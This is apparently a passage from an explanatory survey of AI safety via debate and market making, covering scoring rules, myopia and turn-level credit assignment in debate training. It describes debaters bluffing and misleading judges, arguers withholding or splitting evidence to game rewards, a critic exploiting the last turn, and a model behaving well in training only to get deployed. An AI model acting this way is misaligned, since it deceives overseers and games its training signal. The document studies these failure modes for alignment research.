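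Demski answered that the losing side might never run out of replies. If every argument has some reply that would persuade the judge, the two sides take turns convincing the judge, and the verdict depends on who happens to speak last. A losing debater then has roughly an even chance if it keeps arguing and no chance if it concedes. Shah called this "clawing on to the argument" and pointed out that a debater can do so and still lose.

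A small model shows how much each of them is right about. Only the final verdict counts, and the judge sides with the latest convincing argument. The debate stops after each turn with probability 10%. The honest side always finds a true refutation, while the dishonest side finds a convincing false reply with probability c. Let W be the dishonest side's chance of winning when it is about to speak. It must first find a reply. After that, either the debate stops and it wins, or the honest side answers, the debate continues, and the dishonest side is back where it started:

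W = c(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × W), and therefore W = 0.1c/(1 − 0.81c).

The table shows how often the first speaker wins.

| How often a false reply is available | Opens with the truth | Opens with a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 53% | 53% |
| Nine times in ten | 70% | 37% |
| Half the time | 92% | 17% |
| Never | 100% | 10% |

Opening with the truth is better in every row except the first. A losing debater still keeps arguing wherever it can, since a small chance of winning is better than none, but this doesn't make a lie the better opening. Shah made a similar point about debates in which the players take turns. The second player may do whatever gives it a chance of winning, but one can still use the first player's answer.

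Demski's rule does badly in the second row, where the final verdict clearly favours an honest opening. With the fee, B won't refute a false opening if it expects A to reply whenever A can, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.62, well above 1. The opening then stands whether it is true or false, and A has no reason to prefer the truth.

#### Making the argument end

The outcome now depends on whether the dishonest side runs out of replies. Shah argued that it must when a question's true answer rests on a finite tree of claims whose leaves can be checked. The dishonest side always has to dispute one of the honest side's sub-claims, so the debate narrows, as in the prime-counting example.

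Demski objected that the opponent may refuse to dispute any particular claim. He imagined a player who correctly derives 2 + 2 = 4 in small steps. The opponent answers that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5. When asked which step of the first argument is wrong, the opponent says that it doesn't know, that the full argument may be enormous, and that its own argument proves there is an error somewhere. If the judge accepts this, the debate moves to the opponent's argument, which can continue forever in the same way. Shah preferred rules that make each side address the other's claims. If a dishonest player could still steer the debate towards its own argument, he suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

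*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a stricter version of such rules. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob must either pick one to dispute or show that her argument is too fragile. Suppose she says that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding a false entry by picking one at random. If she lists only 50, a single false entry would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win by pointing out how fragile the argument is.

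The process repeats on the chosen sub-claim down to a fixed depth, where a person judges what is left. Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level (1 in 4 per level becomes 1 in 64 after three), so the debate has to run many times. But honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does.

That protocol adds no penalty for being refuted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which covers the same class of problems, also defines its game as zero-sum, with payoffs that depend on all the messages. But both protocols treat human judgment as a fixed source of answers to simple questions. Neither would help much with the judge Demski had in mind, who approves a route because an AI called it peaceful.

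### If every argument has a refutation

Shah's last objection concerns the first row of the table, where every statement, including a true one, has a persuasive reply. The players therefore cannot tell from the judge's reactions which statements are honest. Shah concluded that in this case no scoring rule based on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Demski's own rule illustrates the problem. In one equilibrium, both debaters refute false arguments and concede to true ones. In another, A refutes whatever B says, true or false, and B always concedes. B has no reason to speak, because it would lose 2 points when A replied. A can refute even true arguments because B won't answer. As long as the chance of stopping is below 50%, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An observer would see the same thing in both equilibria, an opening followed by a concession.

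One way around this problem is to assume that the facts limit what debaters can say. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) make this assumption in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, as Glazer and Rubinstein did before them. They study a listener who hears two better-informed agents. Under this assumption, a debater defending the false answer lacks some of the arguments available to the other side, and a rule for picking the winner can use that difference.

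Demski accepted Shah's conclusion for sufficiently smart players. He added a note to his essay saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring a score that isn't zero-sum, and wrote in the comments that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for the rule to be useful. His reasoning seems sound. The fee is meant for a losing debater who can always find another persuasive lie, but if such lies are always available, no score can single out the honest equilibrium, and if they aren't, a final verdict is already enough to make the liar lose. Shah had argued that Demski's assumptions imply a form of "factored cognition", the idea that hard questions can be broken into parts that a person can check, but he conceded that they don't.

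Demski kept a weaker claim, that honest refutations may be much easier for a model to *find* in training, even if some possible text would be a persuasive reply to every argument. He hoped that a slight initial advantage for honesty would then grow. Opening statements would become honest first, because honest refutations of false ones would be common, then the replies to them, and so on. Training changes a model in small steps, so a debater that had become honest would have to learn a complete strategy of lying at once to benefit from it. Demski offered this as the best version of his position, and admitted that it would be hard to become confident in its assumptions. Shah agreed that an argument of this sort could support debate in practice.

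This argument would differ from the one in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which requires *every* approximate equilibrium to be nearly free of errors. Demski's game doesn't meet that condition, so a developer would have to show which equilibrium training had reached. The claim about ease of finding also applies to final-verdict rewards, so it is only a weak reason to reward debaters turn by turn.

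A small advantage for truth can matter a great deal. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses debaters who know the right answer and mainly want the human to choose the one they announce. Each in turn announces one of two answers, and if they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds. The human doesn't take into account that the debaters selected this evidence. Each piece raises the human's score for the answer it supports by 1, or by 1 + λ if that answer is true.

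If λ is slightly above zero and the debate is long enough, both debaters give the true answer, even if they would slightly prefer the human to be wrong, because a debater who gave the false answer would lose to an opponent who gave the true one. For example, if the human starts out thinking that the false answer is nine times as likely as the true one, and λ is 0.1, the debate needs 22 rounds.

If λ is slightly below zero, the result reverses, and both debaters give the false answer even if they would slightly prefer the human to be right. One commenter on Demski's essay thought this case was more realistic. He gave the example of the argument that nobody can explain where the universe comes from without God. He considers the argument mistaken, but it takes one sentence to state, and his full rebuttal would need a technical account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

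## Paying a debater to move a predicted opinion

The rewards described so far depend on what the judge thinks when a turn ends. Market making instead rewards an arguer for changing a forecast of what the judge will think at the end of the debate. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed it as a variant of debate in *AI safety via market making* (2020), and Demski also recommended it for short-sighted training. If the forecast is good, a bluff earns no reward, because the forecast already accounts for the refutation.

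### The training loop

The scheme has two models and a human, H. A predictor, M, forecasts H's final view of a question. An arguer, Adv, tries to change the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, training repeats these steps:

1. M reads the question and the arguments so far, and forecasts the probability that H will finally give to "yes". Call this pₜ.
2. Adv writes whatever argument it expects to move the forecast furthest, in either direction.
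3. M reads the new argument and forecasts again.

The loop ends when the forecast stops changing or after a set number of steps. H then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*. Training lowers these two losses at every step:

L_M,t = −p* log(pₜ) − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

L_Adv,t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is lowest when its forecast equals p*. Adv's loss is the negative of the shift's size, so a bigger shift earns a bigger reward. After training, the developer discards Adv and uses M to answer questions.

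Suppose the question is whether to choose Bali over Alaska, and H ends at 0.70.

| Adv's argument | M's forecast, before and after | Adv earns | M's loss on the "before" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your passport won't arrive in time | 0.60 → 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| An expedited passport takes two weeks | 0.25 → 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| The expedited service costs extra | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

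The third reward needs one more forecast. The trainer can run M again, as here, or use p* instead.

M's worst forecast is 0.25, which it made because it treated the passport argument as decisive. (Its loss can't fall below 0.61 here, since H never becomes certain.) After many such runs, M should learn to predict the reply about the expedited service. It would then forecast about 0.70 from the start, and Adv would get no reward for either passport argument. A judge in an ordinary debate might still swing from one side to the other.

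Until M has learned this, Adv can earn a large reward by swinging the forecast back and forth. In the example it earns 0.82, although the forecast ends only 0.08 from where it began. Adv argues both sides and never loses reward when the forecast reverses, so its total resembles the two debaters' combined reward under own-turn gains.

#### Where the market comes in

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose "yes" contracts cost $0.60 and "no" contracts $0.40, and a trader with $60 can influence the event. If she can lower its probability to 0.25, she buys 150 "no" contracts, which are then worth $112.50 on average. If she can only raise the probability to 0.70, she buys 100 "yes" contracts, then worth $70 on average. Larger shifts earn her more, although a shift of a given size earns more on the cheaper contract. A stable price therefore suggests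 that nobody can still profit by influencing the event.

In Hubinger's scheme, the event being forecast is H's answer, and arguments are the ways of influencing it. A stable forecast should then be what H would think after hearing every persuasive argument. Hubinger thinks this may be a better target than the outcome of a debate, which covers only the best arguments for two positions.

For open-ended questions, M forecasts the probability of each answer H might write. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to H's actual answer. Adv's loss becomes −KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ)), where Qₜ is the question plus the arguments so far, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the old forecast predicts the new one. This change affects how much reward Adv can get by releasing information slowly.

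### Buying the truth in small pieces

Katja Grace had described a similar payment scheme in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a seller who knows all the evidence but can't be trusted to show all of it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real. Grace proposes paying the seller each time the buyer changes her mind within a set period. If the seller stopped while the buyer was wrong, showing the remaining evidence would earn one more payment, so the seller's best plan should leave the buyer with the right answer.

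The buyer could cheat by changing her mind privately and refusing to admit it. Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act or bet on whatever she officially believes when the period ends. Market making avoids this problem because the trainer records M's forecasts.

Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, concluded that Grace's scheme was untenable. A seller who plans ahead can collect more payments by splitting the evidence into ever smaller pieces. Suppose the buyer leans against a plan and the seller has three documents, two for the plan and one against, each strong enough to change her mind. If she sees them all at once, she changes her mind once. If she sees one for, then the one against, then the other one for, she changes it three times and pays three times as much. She still ends up with the right answer, unless the period ends after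 the second document, which leaves her against the plan.

#### How much splitting earns

Market making rewards Adv for the size of each shift in M's forecast, so Adv gains nothing by splitting up an argument that pushes in only one direction. Moving the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80 earns 0.30 whether it takes one step or ten. To earn more, Adv has to make the forecast swing back and forth.

Suppose there are three reports, each equally likely to favour yes or no, and H will side with the majority. M hasn't seen them, and Adv knows that two favour yes. If Adv presents all three at once, M's forecast moves from 0.50 to 1.00. If Adv presents them in the order yes, no, yes, and M thinks the order is random, the forecast moves from 0.50 to 0.75, back to 0.50, then to 1.00. The table shows what Adv earns under three payment rules, with KL measured in bits.

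| Payment for each step | All at once | Yes, no, yes | Same order, after M has learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee for any shift | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The size of the shift | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The KL divergence | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that Adv always leads with a report from the majority. Once M has learned this, the first report reveals the answer and the other two earn no reward.

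Adv can respond by randomising the order. Even if M knows exactly what Adv is doing, Adv then earns 0.75 for the size of the shifts, averaged over all combinations of reports, compared with 0.50 for presenting everything at once. Under the KL rule, both plans earn an average of 1.00. More generally, if M's forecasts are well calibrated, the average KL rewards add up to the total information that the arguments give about H's answer, however Adv divides them. Splitting a push in one direction even reduces the KL reward. Moving M from 0.50 to 0.80 earns 0.28 bits in one step, but only 0.14 in two equal steps.

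So Christiano's objection applies fully to fixed fees, partly to Hubinger's first loss, and much less to his second. But until M is well calibrated, Adv can gain from swings in M's prediction under all three rules.

Hubinger's own remedy is a myopic Adv, which should immediately present everything that pushes M in its chosen direction. In the example, presenting everything earns 0.50 immediately and presenting one report earns 0.25. With a discount factor γ, the slow plan is worth 0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.5γ², which exceeds 0.50 only when γ is above 0.5. Adv therefore doesn't have to be completely myopic here. Similarly, a debater in an ordinary debate gains from holding back a refutation only if it gives enough weight to later rewards.

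### Is myopia easier to check?

Hubinger sees the need for a myopic arguer as "more of a feature than a bug", arguing that nearly every approach needs some kind of myopia. In ordinary debate, a debater should care only about the current debate, which he calls per-episode myopia. A debater that also cared about its rewards in other debates might behave well in training to get deployed, then stop once it was. Market making needs per-step myopia, in which Adv cares only about its current argument.

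Per-step myopia is stricter than per-episode myopia, but Hubinger expects it to be easier to verify. Verifying it only requires finding out whether the model plans across steps at all. Under per-episode myopia, any capable debater still plans several turns ahead, so a verifier has to work out whether those plans stop at the end of the debate.

He would build the check into training. H, with M's help, estimates the probability that M is not myopic, and the trainer adds that estimate to M's loss and does the same for Adv. H would need tools for inspecting a neural network's internals, and M would need practice on questions about oversight. M also has to be myopic because a forecast can influence what it forecasts, and a farsighted predictor might steer H towards answers that are easy to predict.

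The contrast between the two checks may be less sharp than this suggests. Writing one persuasive argument already takes planning, since the first sentence may prepare for the last, and current models often reason at length before they write anything. An inspector would still have to determine how far ahead the model plans, to distinguish planning within one argument from planning for the next. A single argument is at least much shorter to examine than a whole training run. Hubinger also acknowledges that rewarding each step separately doesn't guarantee a myopic model. It only removes an incentive to be non-myopic.

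### When silence pays

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah argued that training might never reach the stable, truthful forecast. If M gives the right answer immediately and no argument can move it, Adv earns nothing. Adv could do better by sometimes saying nothing, so that M can't predict which arguments H will see.

In Shah's example, M and Adv can see a large number of coin flips that H can't. Adv reveals one coin at a time, and H estimates the number of heads by counting each hidden coin as half a head. Each revealed coin therefore moves H's estimate by half a head. Adv can keep earning reward by varying what it reveals.

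Hubinger replied that this strategy is "highly non-myopic", because Adv would be giving up reward now to stop M from learning. He uses "myopic" to mean that Adv chooses the best argument against M as it currently is, ignoring how Adv's own habits shape M's training.

A one-coin version shows that this reply isn't enough. The coin landed heads, and the question is whether it landed heads. H answers 1.00 if Adv reveals the coin and 0.50 otherwise. There is only one argument, and the trainer scores it against H's final answer, as Hubinger allows.

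| M's forecast | Adv earns by revealing the coin | Adv earns by staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If M correctly forecasts that H will learn the truth, Adv's best choice on that step is to stay silent, even if it ignores all later rewards. But if Adv is usually silent, M's forecast falls, and revealing the coin earns Adv more reward. The only equilibrium is for Adv to reveal the coin half the time and for M to forecast 0.75, although M has the information that the coin is heads. So even with a perfectly myopic Adv, M may give hedged answers to questions when it has the information to answer them with certainty.

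Shah thought self-play in debate was more likely to reach an equilibrium than market making was, because debate is zero-sum. Market making isn't a standard two-player game, since Adv's arguments affect what Adv sees on the next step but its training is supposed to ignore this. Hubinger agreed that further constraints were needed and that nobody knew whether his would work. Shah considered writing a short program to test the coin example.

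### Lies that nobody corrects

M learns to forecast what H will believe, so it will forecast a false belief if false arguments persuade H more than true ones do. Hubinger accepts that market making shares this weakness with debate. His main defence is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote the argument, and on the next step Adv can question that copy or inspect its reasoning. If a lie moves M's forecast from 0.60 to 0.25, exposing the lie moves the forecast back and earns Adv 0.35. As M learns that Adv always exposes such lies, they stop moving its forecast.

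The same model gets a reward of 0.35 for the lie and another 0.35 for the correction. That is acceptable if the correction always follows, but the run may end before it does. One commenter imagined an opening argument so manipulative that H forms an extreme opinion and refuses to read the rest. M's forecast of H's opinion would then be stable and accurate, but H would be wrong. The commenter added that debate has the same problem.

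### What the human has to check

Shah's other main objection was about which questions the method can handle. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but in market making H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented, without trusting whoever wrote them.

If H can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of 64 numbers, a debate can narrow the dispute to a single number in six halvings, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, H has no reason to believe Adv's total for half of the numbers, so the transcript has to contain all 63 additions. In the complexity analogy, Shah placed debate at PSPACE and market making only at NP.

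Hubinger answered that Adv could cite M's forecasts. Adv might say that M gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, so the total is x + y, and H only has to check that one addition. If M is right about every shorter list, only an argument that gives the correct sum can change its forecast for the full list. M first learns single numbers, then pairs, then longer lists. Hubinger changed the proposal so that Adv could consult M on any question, and argued that market making could then in theory solve every problem that a computer can solve.

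But while M is still learning, H would have to trust it on questions that H can't check. Shah worried that Adv would cite M's mistakes and H would reward them. If M had an independent 1% chance of error on each of the 63 additions, it would get all of them right only 53% of the time.

The method also needs each claim to rest on simpler ones. Shah gave the example of M justifying 8 − 5 = 2 by its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and justifying 2 + 5 = 8 by its belief that 8 − 5 = 2. A debate opponent can point out a circle like this if it fits in the transcript. Another commenter thought M would usually get simple cases right first and that correctness would spread to harder ones, but granted that outside mathematics it often isn't clear which case is simpler. Hubinger thought H could in principle insist on simpler claims for any computable question, but Shah doubted that a real person could.

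Some questions may also take H far longer to settle than any question in training. A commenter asked what M would have told someone in 1690 who asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea. Hubinger couldn't say, because the answer depends on how neural networks generalise, and he feared that training would often produce a different model from the intended one. He offered market making as a good training target, not as a way to guarantee that a model reaches it.

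### Language models as traders

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small prototype with openly available language models. The models could play both roles, but Holmes had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a much larger test. The same model played both the predictor, or "market maker", and the arguer, or "trader". The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then argued to move that probability as far as possible, and the market maker judged again. This continued until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another, or for at most ten judgments. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last judgments for 16 models on five sets of two-answer questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in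 percentage points.

| Questions | GPT models | Qwen3 models | Llama 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the justice questions. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones argue poorly and large ones have less room to improve. There are clear exceptions, such as the largest Llama model, which gained 17.0 points on TruthfulQA while the next largest lost 0.6.

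Gho and colleagues prompted existing models to play both roles and didn't train either one with Hubinger's losses, so none of these traders learned from per-step rewards. The market maker also had no human's final opinion to forecast, so its probability was its own current view. The experiment therefore tests whether a model answers better after another copy challenges it several times. It doesn't test whether the payments produce honest arguments, or whether a trained trader would release information slowly or stay silent.

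Even the gains are hard to attribute to the trader, because they are measured against the model's first answer. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider the same number of times without a trader. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point. They assumed that both models took part in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work.

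The stopping rule could also hide the behaviour that worried Christiano. If a trader moved the market maker's probability from 0.50 to 0.59 and then to 0.68, the last three probabilities would be within 0.2 of one another. The run would end as if the market had settled, even if the trader still had a lot of evidence to show.

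## Crediting each turn with the final verdict

Market making needs a second model to forecast what the judge will conclude after an argument. Trainers can instead observe the verdict by playing out the rest of the debate. They pause the debate, have a debater write two or more alternative speeches, continue from each one to the end (a rollout) and compare the verdicts. The versions are identical up to that speech, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the speech or from chance in the later turns. Averaging over many rollouts of each version reduces the effect of chance.

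This gives each speech its own training signal without rewarding debaters for the judge's immediate reaction. The score estimates the expected verdict after that speech, so the reward is still the final verdict and the game is still zero-sum. The debater in the earlier example opened well, blundered in its second turn and then recovered to win. In rollouts from that second turn, most alternatives to the blunder would win more often, so training would discourage the blunder even though the debater won.

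### Two speeches at every turn

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters with a version of this method that they call branching rollouts. Their debates had two turns, and in each turn both sides wrote without seeing the other's speech for that turn. The procedure for one debate is as follows:

1. Choose one debater as the target.
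2. In the first turn, sample two speeches from the target and one from the opponent. This gives two versions of the debate, which share the opponent's speech.
3. Continue each version separately. The opponent writes one second speech in each, and the target writes two. There are now four complete transcripts.
4. Ask the judge for its credence in the target's answer after each transcript.
5. Score each second speech by the one transcript that contains it, and each first speech by the average of its two transcripts.

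The tree yields three pairs of competing speeches, one pair from the first turn and two from the second.

Suppose A is the target, and its two openings are the bluff and the sound argument from the earlier two-turn example.

| A's opening | B's second speech | Credence in A at the end of each transcript | Score for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Refutes the bluff | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.20 |
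| Bluff | Misses the flaw | 0.84 and 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Sound argument | Gives its best reply | 0.64 and 0.56 | 0.60 |

Only one of the first two rows can occur in a given tree. The sound argument scores 0.40 more than the bluff if B refutes the bluff, but 0.20 less if B misses the flaw. The judge's immediate reaction would have favoured the bluff in both cases, by 0.80 to 0.65.

Both transcripts after the bluff contain the same second speech by B, so averaging them reduces the effect of chance on A's second speech but not on whether B finds the refutation. On average, the sound argument scores higher only if B refutes more than one bluff in three. The same threshold applies to a fully farsighted debater under net change payments.

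More rollouts don't help if the opponent hardly ever finds the refutation, because the bluff's average score still settles at about 0.80. Rollouts measure how well a speech does against the current opponent, which may be much weaker than the best possible one.

The tree experiment by Arcadia Alignment deals with this by giving more weight to the most damaging critiques, but the weighting has to be heavy. Suppose one critique in a pool of 50 contains the refutation and the others leave the judge at 0.80. The bluff scores 0.79 under a plain average and 0.69 if the critic selects the best of 10 draws, which is still above the sound argument's 0.60. The critic has to choose from at least 21 draws before the sound argument scores higher. Such heavy selection also favours any false critique that fools the judge.

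### Turning scores into training

Arnesen and colleagues trained on the pairs with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The standard version uses only the information about which response was better. The variant also uses the size of the gap. If two speeches score r₁ and r₂, training aims for a probability of

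1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

that the first is preferable. In the example, this is 94% for the sound argument against a refuted bluff. For the two second speeches that scored 0.64 and 0.56 it is only 64%, so a small gap, which may be due to chance, has little influence. When B misses the flaw, however, training aims for 80% in favour of the bluff.

Arnesen and colleagues tried two other scores, the logarithm of the judge's credence and its log-odds. Both produced better debaters than standard DPO, but the model trained on the plain credence beat them in 59% and 58% of debates respectively.

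### What the debaters learned

The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model now several generations old. It first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from Michael and colleagues' human debaters and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters. Two rounds of branching rollouts then added 7,512 pairs of speeches each. As in those earlier studies, the debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a story, and the judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

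The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the right answer only half the time. Calibration matters more here than in a study that only counts winners, because the judge's credence is the reward.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. The judge also became more accurate, by 4 percentage points, when it read debates between two copies of the trained model, although the reward never depended on which answer was right. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words than they had before this training.

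Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants with branching rollouts. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. In the final model, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech repeated quotations from the first, even though the prompt asked for new material. The consultants' training also carried over to other judges less well than the debaters' did. The correlation between a model's success with the trained judge and its success with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

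Debaters and consultants both received credit for the final verdict, so that credit alone doesn't explain why the debaters' speeches became more useful. The reason is probably that debaters had an opponent. One-turn contests support this explanation. A one-turn debate looks exactly like two consultancies side by side, but from about halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with models trained as debaters than with models trained as consultants.

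#### Little sign of refutation

The opponent seems to have helped much more by presenting the other side's evidence than by refuting anything. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of informing the judge, averaging over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the judge's credences averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants together, neither of whom has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
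| A debate | 77% |

Only the debaters could answer each other, and this gained at most two points over the third row. Verdicts were as accurate when debaters were trained for a single turn, with no chance for rebuttal, as they were in two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues later found a similar result with stronger models when they removed rebuttals from debates on code and logic.

This limits what we can learn about bluffs from the study. A rollout lowers a bluff's score only if the opponent finds the refutation and the refutation changes the judge's verdict. If the verdict is still 0.80 after the refutation, the bluff scores 0.80. If second speeches seldom changed the verdict in these debates, the judge's verdicts right after the openings would have ranked most of them in the same order as the rollouts did. A per-turn reward might then have produced very similar debaters.

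### Noise

Suppose a debater wins 60% of debates after giving one speech and 50% after giving another. If each speech gets a single rollout and the judge only names a winner, the better speech scores higher 30% of the time, the worse one scores higher 20% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. It takes about 200 rollouts of each speech for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Training can tolerate many wrong comparisons because they average out over thousands of pairs, but they slow it down.

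Asking the judge for a credence instead of a winner reduces the noise. Averaging several of the judge's votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, also helps, but it removes only the noise from the judge's own inconsistency, and the later speeches still vary from one rollout to the next.

In self-play, the opponent also changes during training, so a speech that won earlier may lose now. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on zero-sum games, reduces the resulting noise by comparing each result with the average for the same role. If critics win 80% of debates, a proposer's win counts as +0.80 and its loss as −0.20, while a critic's win counts as only +0.20. *MARSHAL* (2025) applies the same correction to turn-level scores. Subtracting the average doesn't change what a debater should do, but without it much of a debater's score would reflect the role it was assigned.

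The debaters in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* were trained with this correction but without credit for individual turns. The trainers ran eight debates per question and scored each speech by its debater's result for the whole debate. In four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposal in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct proposals. Branching would not have fixed this, because if the manoeuvre wins debates, it gets a high score from rollouts too, and training may find it sooner.

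### Longer debates

Branching at every turn doubles the number of transcripts each time the target speaks. The table shows the size of one tree when both sides speak at the same time.

| Turns per debater | Speeches to write | Transcripts to judge | Pairs of openings | Pairs of last speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 93 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,024 | 1 | 512 |

Each pair still takes only three speeches, but at least half of the pairs compare last speeches, where credit is easiest to assign because the verdict follows immediately. A ten-turn tree compares only one pair of openings, though it does so very precisely because each score is based on 512 transcripts.

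A trainer could instead branch only at the opening and play each version out once. In a ten-turn debate this takes 39 speeches, so the number of speeches in one full tree would be enough to compare openings on 78 questions. Each comparison would be far noisier, but the model would learn from many more situations. Kenton and colleagues branch at one randomly chosen turn, which spreads the comparisons over the whole debate.

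Arcadia Alignment's experiment ran into the same exponential growth with only three turns. The researchers suggest using Monte Carlo tree search instead, which would take less compute because it runs most of its rollouts on promising branches. But they would then have to rerun the search each time they changed how strongly each side selects.

### Predicting the verdict instead of playing it out

Trainers can avoid extra rollouts by training a value model, which reads an unfinished transcript and predicts the final result. *VETTA* (2026) does this for AI agents that act over many turns. One small network makes predictions for both whole turns and individual tokens, so training can credit a good turn and the choices within it that mattered. To save computation, the network uses only the early layers of the model the agent started from.

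A value model can score a speech in two ways. Suppose the model gives A a 0.50 chance of winning before the bluff and 0.80 after, and A then loses.

- The actual result minus the earlier prediction is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50. This is noisy, but it includes the effect of the refutation.
- The later prediction minus the earlier one is 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30. This is less noisy, but it rewards the bluff because the value model overrated it.

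If the value model reacts as the judge does, the second score equals an own-turn gain. A well-trained value model would have learned from earlier debates that such bluffs usually lose, so it would predict a much lower chance of winning after the bluff. It can learn this only if opponents have been refuting the bluffs, so it has the same weakness as rollouts. Its predictions also become outdated when the opponent improves.

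Zhang describes ITPO, a method that uses even less compute and derives a reward for each turn from the final outcome without training a separate reward model. It did about as well as trained turn-level value models with a fraction of the compute. The tests involved tutoring and recommendations, where no opponent was trying to refute the system.

#### Dividing the credit afterwards

Another approach is to ask a language model, after the conversation ends, which utterances deserve credit for the result. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains agents for negotiation and other social tasks this way, and its ablations, which remove one component at a time, support crediting single utterances. In a debate, the model assigning credit would read the refutation along with the bluff. But if it were no better than the judge at recognising a good refutation, it could still credit the wrong speech.

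Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAVOIR* that this method considers only the conversation that took place. An utterance may have made a good outcome likely even if the conversation ended badly. They instead remove different sets of an agent's utterances from a conversation, along with the partner's replies to them, and play each shortened version to the end with a simulated partner. An utterance's credit is its Shapley value, which is how much adding it improves the expected result, averaged over every order in which the utterances could be added.

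Suppose an agent makes two utterances, and the expected result is 0.50 with neither, 0.60 with only the first, 0.50 with only the second and 0.80 with both. The first adds 0.10 alone and 0.30 when the second is already there, so its credit is the average, 0.20. The second adds nothing alone and 0.20 when the first is already there, so its credit is 0.10. The credits add up to 0.30, the whole improvement.

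An exact calculation for n utterances needs 2ⁿ versions of the conversation, so Feng and colleagues sample at most 200 and play each out twice. On the hardest social tasks, with GPT-4o as the partner, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals, compared with 6.68 for the Sotopia-RL method. *Sotopia-RL* reports 7.17 for that method on the hard tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

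Removing a bluff together with its refutation would penalize the bluff correctly. But later speeches in a debate often refer to earlier ones, so many of the shortened transcripts would make little sense, and the judge's verdicts on them might be uninformative.

#### Mixing both kinds of reward

Some methods reward each turn partly for its immediate result and partly for the final outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes one called MT-GRPO, which gives an agent's early turns credit for things like search quality, plus a share of the final reward. This is reasonable when the immediate reward measures something useful in itself. In a debate it would measure the judge's reaction, so bluffing would again increase a debater's total reward if the immediate reward had enough weight.

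### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained matched groups of debaters, one rewarded for the judge's immediate reactions and the other for final verdicts. The closest evidence comes from persuasion and social games, and it doesn't settle how the two rewards compare in debate.

*ToMAP* (2025) shows why trainers are drawn to immediate rewards. The researchers found it hard to train a persuader on whole conversations, so they split them into single turns. They reward each turn based on how the listener's agreement changes after that turn and the listener's reply. The setup has no opposing persuader who could win the listener back.

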